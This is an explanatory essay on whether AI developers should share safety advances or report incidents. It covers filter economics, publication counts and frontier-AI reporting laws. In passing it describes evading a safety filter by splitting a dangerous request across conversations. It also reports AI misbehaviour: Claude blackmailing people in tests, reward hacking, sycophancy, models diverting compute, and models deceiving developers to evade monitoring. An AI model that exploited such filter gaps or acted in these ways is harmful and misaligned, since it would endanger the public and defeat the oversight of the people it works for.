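# Sharing safety improvements among competing AI developers: mandatory reporting or proprietary advances

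## What safety information is and who can receive it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By building and selling these models, they learn about safety, including how users can trick a model into helping with a crime, how often a safeguard fails, and which training techniques make a model less likely to deceive. Some of this knowledge takes the form of safety advances, which are methods, tools, datasets or findings that make an AI system's failure or misuse less likely or less harmful. A company can publish its safety knowledge, give it to a government, share it privately with competitors, or keep it to itself.

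People disagree about which of these the law should require. Some want compulsory reporting, a legal duty to give specified information to a public authority. Others want safety advances to remain the property of whoever paid for them. A third group wants companies to exchange them voluntarily, with some protection from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. These arguments are easily confused because "safety information" covers very different things, and a good reason to make a company report an accident may not justify making it hand over source code.

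### Five kinds of information

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a defined danger threshold. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Published definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, reserves "incident" for real-world events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) also counts behaviour that could cause harm, which includes near misses. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses a separate term, "AI hazards", for potential dangers. Anyone drafting a reporting law has to choose a definition, and a narrow one would exclude near misses.

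A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident, whether or not it has done so yet. The usual example is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. An incident has a date, whereas a vulnerability stays until somebody repairs it, and the same one can sit in several companies' models at once. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. (Private exchanges would leave few public traces, so this is weaker than proof that nobody shares.)

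Test results are measurements of a model or a safeguard, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. A score alone is hard to interpret. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, therefore promise to give the EU's AI Office both their scores and an explanation of how they ran and scored each relevant test. They also promise to attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

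Safety methods are the remedies themselves: a training technique, a monitoring tool, a filter. The quarrel over proprietary advances is mostly about these.

The last kind of information describes a company's safety procedures, which developers usually publish as "safety frameworks". A framework sets out who decides on a release, which test results would delay it and what safeguards the company intends to have in place by then. Competitors who read one learn what the company has promised but very little about how to build anything.

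### Four recipients, by duty or by choice

A company can send safety information to the public, a regulator, an industry body or directly to a rival, either because the law requires it or because the company chooses to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) classifies reporting systems along seven dimensions, including the reporter's anonymity and what happens after a report arrives. The most useful distinctions for comparing policies across all five kinds of information are who receives the information and whether the law requires its disclosure.

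Public disclosure reaches everyone, including attackers, and cannot be undone. A regulator can keep information secret and ask follow-up questions, but it may lack the engineers to act on the answers. Rivals have the engineers, but a company least wants to help them. An industry body can act as an intermediary and limit what each company does with the others' information. This is confidential exchange, in which information stays with named recipients under rules on use and secrecy. The main such body in AI is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

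| Recipient | By duty | By choice |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Large developers publish safety frameworks under California law | Anthropic publishes error rates for its weapons filter |
| A regulator | Developers report serious incidents to California or to the EU's AI Office | A developer briefs an agency on a worrying new capability |
| An industry body | Chemical makers registering the same substance had to join a common forum, until 2018 | FMF members exchange warnings about vulnerabilities and threats |
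| A rival | A chemical maker's animal-test data is open to later registrants, for a share of the cost | OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety-testing exercise |

Two of the duties in the table come from European chemicals law because AI law has no close counterpart. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the 2025 joint exercise in the last cell as an example of direct collaboration between developers.

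Developers' commitments to share safety information can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 50% for sharing information with governments and industry peers. The company had written that it "may" engage governments and would "aim to" tell them about a model posing an unmitigated risk to public safety, and the assessors wanted a more precise commitment.

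### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, happens mostly before anything has gone wrong, and depends on trust. Incident reporting follows a particular event and goes only from the company to an authority, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, and the affected company's own staff do most of it.

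Suppose thieves copy a model from a developer's servers. Engineers cut off the intruders' access that night (response). Within days, the company notifies the authorities (reporting). A month later, its security team tells other developers what signs of a similar break-in to watch for (sharing). The forum warns against assuming that a law requiring the notification would by itself make the engineers respond faster.

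The forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than mandatory reporting, because broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot and make companies wary of raising early warnings. That position is convenient for an organisation whose members would have to do the reporting, though the worry about losing serious cases among minor ones is reasonable. By contrast, under the EU's code a near miss can oblige a developer to update its risk report on a model, and incident reports must include any related pattern in the developer's near-miss data.

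### One filter, disclosed step by step

Company A, a hypothetical developer, has a chatbot with a filter against biological weapons. The filter is a second, smaller AI model that reads each request and draft reply and blocks those that would help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Company A's figures are also invented, but filters of this type exist.

The least a developer can disclose about a safety filter is that it exists. This harms hardly anyone. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, an Anthropic help page, tells customers about the filter and adds that it sometimes blocks legitimate requests, so a biologist who gets a refusal knows why. Rivals learn that another developer thought a filter was worth using, and an attacker learns what a first attempt would have revealed anyway.

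The next type of safety information is the filter's measured error rates, meaning how often it lets dangerous requests through and how often it blocks harmless ones. Say Company A's filter misses 3 in 100 skilled attacks and blocks 2 in 1,000 harmless biology questions. If customers ask a million such questions a day, the filter blocks 2,000 of them. With these numbers, customers can compare products, a regulator can ask whether missing 3 in 100 attacks is good enough, and rivals can try to do better. But Company A may lose business to a competitor whose filter refuses fewer requests, even if it refuses fewer because it catches fewer attacks. Attackers can also compare companies' miss rates to decide which chatbot to try first.

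Anthropic has published numbers of this sort. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the company's filter and 4.4% of the time with it. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this earlier version of the filter used 23.7% more compute and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

Sharing known failures is different because it can also help attackers. Suppose Company A's engineers find that the filter misses a dangerous request if the user splits it across five separate conversations. A rival could check its own filter for this gap in an afternoon, but an attacker could exploit the gap just as quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for this problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone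 to cause it.

*Types of information hazards* draws on Bostrom's paper to describe grades of such hazards. An attention hazard arises from merely pointing at something dangerous, an idea hazard from a general idea without the details, and a data hazard from the details themselves. The claim that splitting requests works is an idea hazard, while the five exact messages are a data hazard. Repairing the filter removes most of the danger to Company A, but a rival with the same gap stays exposed, so warning other developers privately before publishing anything seems the sensible course.

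Company A might also explain its method, which was to write a list of forbidden and permitted topics, have a large model produce thousands of practice questions from the list, and train the small model to tell the forbidden questions from the permitted ones. With that explanation, a rival could build its own filter much sooner. The people who gain most are those whom misuse of the rival's chatbot would have hurt, and they may have no dealings with Company A. Economists call a benefit or harm a spillover when it falls on parties other than the company that caused it. An epidemic that began with a rival's chatbot would be a harmful spillover, because it would also affect Company A's customers.

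Knowledge of the method can also become a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to keep from anyone. Knowledge always meets the first condition, but it meets the second only once it is out, and until then Company A can exclude whomever it likes. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues describe this imbalance for incidents, where the company that shares one suffers the harm, chiefly bad publicity, while the benefits spread widely. Sharing a method creates a similar imbalance, except that the company loses a lead over its competitors.

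Company A would also lose trade secret protection. The law protects commercially valuable information as a trade secret for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection covers theft and breaches of confidence, but not a rival's independent discovery of the same method. Publication permanently ends the protection, but confidential disclosure to a regulator generally does not. This is one reason companies object less to reporting than to publishing.

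The training data and the code are at the far end of the range. The data would save a rival a lot of work, but it also contains thousands of dangerous questions sorted by topic, which could guide someone who wanted to cause harm. With the code and the finished filter, a rival could install the filter almost as is, and outside researchers could check the 3 in 100 figure. But an attacker could also run a private copy and test attacks on it until one got through, and Company A couldn't stop them by closing an account.

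Company A's commercial loss grows fairly steadily along this scale, but the danger to everyone else does not, because one sentence about an unrepaired gap may help an attacker more than forty pages on how the filter works.

### Reporting the failure, keeping the remedy

A law can require a developer to report a failure without requiring it to share the fix. Suppose someone exploits the split-request gap and people die. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, the incident report must include four items, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company's internal use of a model played a part. The report does not have to include how Company A then closed the gap.

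The EU's code goes much further. After a death, the company has ten days from learning that its model was involved to send a first report, which includes what it has done or plans to do in response. The final report adds a root-cause analysis covering any safeguard that failed. Under the same European Commission text, the company also describes all its safety measures for the model to the AI Office, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The Office may therefore learn quite a lot about the filter, although these commitments call for a description and not the filter's software code.

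Company B, a rival, has no right to any of this information. EU confidentiality rules cover what the Office receives, and the public summary can omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Felstead lists the two things Company B might want as separate forms of collaboration: news of incidents and near misses, which keeps others from repeating a mistake, and the exchange of methods, which lets them adopt a technique that works. Sometimes the news is nearly enough, because an engineer who hears that split requests get through will soon think of checking a user's conversations together. But if Company B learns only that the filter misses 3 in 100 skilled attacks, and nobody outside Company A knows how it got the figure that low, Company B still has to solve the whole problem.

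## Why AI companies publish some safety advances and withhold others

No law requires Company A, the hypothetical developer with the biological-weapons filter, to tell Company B how the filter works, so its managers must decide whether to share it. The simplest way to think about their decision is to compare what the company would lose by publishing with what it would save.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose publishing the method would cost Company A $20 million, mostly from customers leaving once rivals' filters are as good as its own. Five companies sell similar chatbots, and an epidemic that began with any one of them would hurt all five through lawsuits, emergency rules and lost public trust in chatbots. If rivals adopt the method, the chance of such an epidemic falls by 0.1 percentage point. The epidemic would cost each company $5 billion and the public $100 billion.

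One-thousandth of $5 billion is $5 million. Company A would be paying $20 million to save $5 million, so it withholds the method. But the five companies together would save $25 million and the public $100 million, for a total of $125 million, which is more than six times what publication costs. (The true cost to society is probably below $20 million, because customers who leave Company A take their money to a rival, whose gain offsets part of the loss.)

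Company A publishes if the accident would cost each company more than $20 billion. At $25 billion, for example, publishing saves it $25 million. Below $20 billion, it withholds the advance no matter how much the public would lose, because it doesn't count the public's $100 billion loss.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is the least certain. A sales team can make a fair guess at how many customers would leave, but nobody has a record of chatbot-assisted epidemics from which to estimate how much a filter reduces their frequency. The figure also depends on whether rivals adopt the method, and they may ignore it if it is slow or expensive to run. A manager who has to defend publishing must therefore weigh a loss of customers that looks well estimated against a safety benefit that looks like a guess, which makes secrecy easier to justify.

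### When every company has something to publish

Rivals presumably know useful things too. Suppose each of the five companies holds one such method, with the same $20 million cost of publication and the same effect on the chance of an accident, and suppose the effects add up. Company A's net gain then depends on what the others do:

| | No rival publishes | All four rivals publish |
|---|---|---|
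| Company A publishes | −$15 million | +$5 million |
| Company A withholds | $0 | +$20 million |

If all five companies publish, each is $5 million better off than if none do. But each company is $15 million better off withholding, whatever the others choose, so none of them publishes. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone cooperated but each has a reason not to.

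Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed competition between AI companies in these terms. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, were writing about how much companies spend on making their systems safe, not about what they publish, but the reasoning carries over. In their model a company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

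where p is the probability it assigns to the other side's cooperating. The other letters are its payoffs: a if both sides cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and d if neither cooperates. Cooperation becomes more attractive as trust (p) rises, as a and b rise, and as c and d fall.

With Company A's numbers (a = 5, b = −15, c = 20, d = 0), the left side is $15 million below the right at every value of p. Urging companies to trust each other more would therefore achieve nothing here unless the payoffs also changed.

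Rivals could change these incentives by paying for safety advances. Company A's method would save each of the other four companies $5 million, so if each paid $4 million for it, each of the five companies would come out $1 million ahead. The deal would fail if one rival refused, and each has a reason to hold out for a smaller share of the payment. Companies can also pay each other in kind for advances by exchanging them privately through a body like the FMF.

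Repeated dealings also encourage companies to share. Askell and colleagues point out that companies which expect to deal with each other again can reward cooperation and retaliate against its absence. Suppose the five companies each publish one method a year for as long as all of them keep doing so. A company that withholds gains $15 million in the first year but forgoes $5 million in each later year, so after three more years the gain is gone. But the threat of retaliation works only if rivals notice the withholding, and when a company stops publishing, they can't tell whether it had anything to publish.

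### Why customers, courts and regulators may not close the gap

Companies in most industries make their products reasonably safe because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. Askell and colleagues give several reasons why these pressures may be weaker in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any better than passengers can judge aviation software, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan if a failure might be catastrophic. Regulators have much the same difficulty judging safety, and developers can move to another country to avoid rules they dislike.

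Many of the likely harms would also fall on people outside the company. The company pays for these only if a court or regulator makes it, and it can't pay more than it owns. If Company A is worth $5 billion, it can lose at most $5 billion, even in an accident that does $125 billion of damage. By this reasoning, the largest developers have the most reason to publish safety advances, since they have well over $20 billion to lose, while a small company with little to lose may give little weight to the risk of an accident.

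The paper treats companies as pure profit-seekers to study a bad case, but it describes that picture as implausible because the people who run and work for AI companies also care about harm. It also assumes that being first to market is worth a lot, while acknowledging research on other industries in which latecomers often did better by copying the leader. If that is true of AI, the $20 million figure should be lower. Drug companies also race each other, but they haven't abandoned safety, most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers have together made carelessness expensive. The paper's remark that there was little regulation aimed at AI is out of date, now that California and the EU have laws on frontier models.

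Stronger liability may not lead companies to publish more. A company that expects to pay for accidents has more reason to prevent them, including accidents at rival companies if those would hurt it too, but it also has more reason to avoid putting its own failures in writing.

### Reasons to publish

The sum above includes only one benefit of publishing, a lower chance of a shared accident. Other benefits may well matter more in practice because they arrive sooner.

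Reputation is an obvious reason to publish safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect developers known for safety to attract customers and talented staff more easily. Research does little for a company's reputation if nobody outside has heard of it. The effect on hiring is probably strongest for research that customers don't notice, such as interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability does little for a company's reputation with most customers in the near term, but engineers looking for a job can recognise good work when they read it.

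Reputation can also be a reason for secrecy, if a developer profits from being safer than its competitors. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that draws partly on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies, suggests that a developer might want to be "the only safe lab". A commenter objected that this makes sense only for everyday failures. A catastrophe would harm a business whichever developer it bought from, the commenter argued, so the business has no selfish reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes catastrophes slightly less likely. A business that paid out of public spirit should reward the supplier for publishing its research as well as for doing it. The post's author replied that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is both a warning of something worse and a nuisance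 that a business would pay to avoid.

If the reader is right, companies should profit most from keeping secret the methods that prevent annoyances, and methods that prevent only catastrophes should be the easiest to get them to share. The reply suggests that few methods prevent only catastrophes.

Companies may also publish to influence regulation. Governments increasingly want developers to test their models, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer designing the tests themselves. That can be harmless, since a company knows which tests fit its way of working, or it can produce tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Either way, a regulator can adopt a company's test only after the company has described it. This gives companies much more reason to publish tests and safety frameworks than to publish instructions for building a filter.

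An AI company may share a safety advance because a rival's accident could hurt it too. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes a paper by Askell and colleagues, gives the example of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Afterward, American nuclear companies set up and funded a private body to inspect their plants and circulate the results among them. This motive is strongest when the public blames the technology rather than the company. If one company's chatbot helped start an epidemic, its rivals would find it hard to prove that their own chatbots would have refused, because such events are too rare to compare track records. By contrast, a company whose model writes bad code loses customers to one whose model writes good code, and the industry as a whole loses nothing.

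### Reasons to withhold

Safer models are often better products, so developers have a commercial reason to keep safety methods to themselves. The forum post gives the example of a technique that reliably stops reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without really doing it. Customers would pay for such a technique. The post also suggests that a company might withhold methods until governments tighten the law, so that it can comply before its competitors can. It describes a similar pattern among makers of self-driving cars, citing a 2025 interview study in which employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge and one called data "the new gold".

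Some safety methods also make models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more like the highly rated ones. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models much more helpful and did a lot to turn them into chatbots that companies could sell. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research and capability research have no clear boundary. A developer who withholds such a method can sincerely argue that publishing it would speed up less careful rivals, which would shrink the one-in-a-thousand improvement or even reverse it. Withholding the method also protects the developer's lead, and outsiders, and possibly the decision-makers themselves, can't tell which reason was decisive.

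Companies may also withhold safety information to avoid legal trouble. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes companies' secrecy about their deployed systems as a rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. Detailed records of how people use a chatbot may show that it is biased, leaks private information or manipulates users, which companies do not want to publicize. Outside researchers need these records to measure harm. Strauss and colleagues would give companies some legal protection in return for access. Academics would see limited samples, and accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements.

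Companies may withhold research that would embarrass them, even when nobody would sue over it. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the forum post's author that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Publishing a solution can be awkward if it works but costs too much to use, because people may ask why the company isn't using it. A company that publishes unflattering findings gets bad publicity that its quieter competitors avoid. One commenter on the post recalled that when Anthropic reported that its model Claude had blackmailed people in tests, many news articles treated this as a scandal about Claude, although few other developers were publishing research of that kind.

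Some secrecy protects the public from information hazards like Company A's split-request gap. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research, which includes making models resist deliberate attacks, is especially likely to stay unpublished for this reason. According to the forum post, early results may also cause false alarm, and a model trained on papers about misbehaving AI might learn to misbehave, though the post's author isn't sure this risk outweighs the benefits of publishing.

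Finally, papers take time to write. Much safety work consists of engineering improvements too small for a journal to publish, and a team with a model to release next month has more urgent work. The forum post is mainly about deliberate hoarding, but its author thinks that mundane explanations like these probably account for most unpublished safety research. This matters for policy because companies that lack time to write papers could publish short, rough research notes instead, whereas a shorter format would not persuade a company to give up a $20 million advantage.

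### What employees say

The best-documented change is at Google DeepMind. *On closed-door AI safety research* recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers now had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become particularly wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini, its main model, look bad. These concerns match two of the motives above, product advantage and avoiding embarrassment. But the reported embargo covers generative AI papers in general, so it is not evidence of a policy aimed at safety work.

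An embargo is also much better than silence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting six months cuts the advantage Company A loses by publishing from $20 million to $4 million, because by then it has signed up its customers for the year. The expected saving from a safer industry is still a little under $5 million, so Company A publishes late instead of never. But if it would have published immediately anyway, the embargo exposes the public to six months of avoidable risk with no benefit.

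Accounts from OpenAI seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, is published. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing a large number of people who work mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. He said that long-range existential risks were not the company's focus. But Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao acknowledged that a typical colleague might feel more pressure than he did.

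A senior Anthropic researcher told the post's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. More recently, another said that staff were generally free to publish and that teams weighed a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. If this is accurate, staff time limits publication there more than rivalry does. But both accounts come from employees describing their own employer, and the post's author describes the evidence as neither thorough nor balanced.

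### Counting papers

Several groups have tried to replace anecdotes with numbers. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by subject:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities and tendencies | 9 |
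| Six other subjects, including honesty and power-seeking | 11 |
| Controlling models that developers can't trust | 0 |

Work on human feedback has the most published papers in the table, even though it improves products more than any other category and might therefore be expected to stay secret. Companies may be willing to share this work, or they may do so much of it that publishing a small fraction still puts it first. The count does not distinguish these explanations, because it depends on both how much research a company does and what share it publishes. Ten robustness papers might be the entire output of a small programme or a tenth of the output of a large one.

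Strauss and colleagues worked on a larger scale, examining 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With credit divided among co-authors, these papers made up 16% of the companies' research on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The company papers dealt mostly with training and testing models before release. Only four of the 1,178 papers addressed moderation and filtering, the field that includes Company A's filter. This fits French-Owen's remark about practical safety work going unpublished.

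Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that the companies and universities published less AI research of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. The fall came before the *Financial Times* report. They mention commercial secrecy as a possible cause, but also DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the developer of the Gemini product, which would have reduced the number of papers even under the old rules.

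Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), which used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51. But most of the growth came from people with no detectable link to the companies, safety organisations and funders that the study tracked. Those groups were linked to 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 in 2026. Published safety research can therefore grow quickly even if companies become more secretive. The study also leaves out blog posts and company reports, where developers publish a lot of their work.

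Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looked at what companies post on their own sites. Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title as being about safety or not. By this count, Anthropic's safety share had fallen steadily while OpenAI's had risen. A commenter then pointed out that the count had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many safety posts, and Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

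Another commenter objected, more damagingly, that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the denominator of a safety share calculated from public work is incomplete too. For example, a hypothetical developer with 20 safety projects and 100 capability projects a year devotes about 17% of its research to safety. If it publishes ten of each, its public safety share is 50%. If it publishes ten safety papers and no capability papers the next year, the share rises to 100%, although the company has done no more safety work and has published less overall.

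Finding out what a company withholds requires a list of the research it has done. The forum post proposes that independent auditors see all of a developer's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify whether the developer shares a reasonable part of it. The auditors could compare how much research was done with how much was shared, but they would also need the technical knowledge to recognise an important result and the judgement to distinguish hoarding from legitimate caution.

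### The transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how many of 100 items they disclosed, ranging from the sources of their training data to their usage policies. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

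Some of this decline comes from changes in measurement. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) acknowledges that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the list of items. In 2024, every company scored had submitted its own report, while for 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But changes in method don't explain some specific reversals. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained.

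The five FMF members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little reward for a high one. If so, reputation gives companies a reason to be respectably open but little reason to go further, so it does little to offset a $20 million loss. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and may have scored higher because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

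The index is only loosely connected to the dispute over safety advances, because most of its items concern data, computing power, use and effects on society. A company could score well without revealing how its safeguards work. The findings on safety testing are more relevant. Developers usually publish their test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Companies have a reason to publish even results that nobody can check, because good ones improve their image.

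### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that every model it examined from either company, except OpenAI's o3, showed some tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Most of the reasons to withhold were weak in this case. The models were already on sale, so neither company gave its rival early access to a product. The exercise mainly produced test results, and publishing those gives away much less than publishing a method. Embarrassment was easier to bear because both companies accepted it at once, whereas a developer that criticises itself alone looks worse than a competitor that says nothing. Askell and colleagues had recommended in 2019 that rivals open up in steps small enough that neither would gain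 much by backing out. The joint tests were a step of that size. Neither company had to disclose how to build a filter, which would have been a considerably larger step.

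## The case for compulsory reporting to government

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which of each other's models to test in 2025 and which results to publish. Supporters of compulsory reporting want to take some of that choice away from developers. Most would require a developer to tell a public authority about its most serious failures and how it handles the largest risks, but would let it keep nearly everything else private.

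### Why supporters want a legal duty

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Noam Kolt and colleagues observe that reducing the risks of frontier systems requires current, reliable information about them, and that the organisations building and running the systems have most of it. If those organisations reported safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society, developers could make better decisions about risk and policymakers could write better-targeted rules.

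A Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve co-writers, *Trust but Verify* (2026), describes the regulator's problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, while a late one leaves people exposed. Compulsory reporting is a way to act in the meantime, because the state can collect evidence now and decide later which rules it supports. The report takes its title from an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed to the state's governor. Companies design their own precautions, since they have the expertise, and public bodies check what the companies claim. (One of the Carnegie writers has since joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives incident reports.)

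These arguments would also justify voluntary reporting; the case for making it compulsory rests on incentives. In the hypothetical epidemic, Company A counts its own $5 billion loss and ignores the $120 billion that falls on its rivals and the public, so it has too little reason to warn anyone about a failure or to share a method. If reporting is voluntary, it will tend to admit the failures that are least damaging to admit. The California Legislature reached a similar view of actual companies, writing in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

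Requiring every developer to report also protects the companies that do. If all developers had to report findings like Anthropic's on blackmail, a report would no longer make one company look unusually dangerous, and companies that disclose such findings would stop losing business to those that don't. Brookings makes the related point that much of SB 53 writes into law practices the major companies already claim to follow, which makes competition fairer.

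The last part of the argument is that mandatory reporting could help engineers find the causes of rare failures sooner. Suppose a certain kind of failure happens at each of five companies about once every five years, and engineers need three cases to see the common cause. A company studying only its own failures would wait about 15 years, and would probably attribute the first case to bad luck. An office that received reports from all five companies would have three cases in about three years. The companies would otherwise have about 15 such failures over 15 years, so pooling reports could prevent about 12 of them, but only if the office recognises the pattern and tells the companies.

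### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of these:

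- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

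The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. On a strict reading, a chatbot that helped a poisoner kill 40 people would not trigger a report.

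The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same Cal OES portal.

The law keeps incident reports from the public by exempting them from California's public-records act. The office or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. From January 1, 2027, the office must write an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

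Besides reporting accidents, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

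Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has the same duty to report an incident but isn't subject to this fine.

The fine is small for a large developer. Suppose Company A expects that reporting an incident will cost it $4 million in lawyers' fees and lost contracts, and thinks the state has a one-in-four chance of discovering an incident it hides. The expected fine for hiding it is at most $250,000. A company that weighed only these amounts would hide the incident. Supporters can reply that concealment has other, larger consequences. A misleading public statement about catastrophic risk is a separate violation, and the law forbids developers to retaliate against employees in safety roles who tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger.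 A company that hides an incident therefore has to rely on everyone who knows about it staying silent.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act originally differed from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties, but amendments signed in March 2026 brought the two laws closely into line, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The main remaining difference for incident reports is the deadline. New York gives developers 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

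Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), says it closely mirrors the other two. Developers must report certain safety incidents to state authorities, and the largest must publish frameworks. Unlike the other two, the Illinois law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones elsewhere, and called the spread of such laws from a few large states a kind of reverse federalism.

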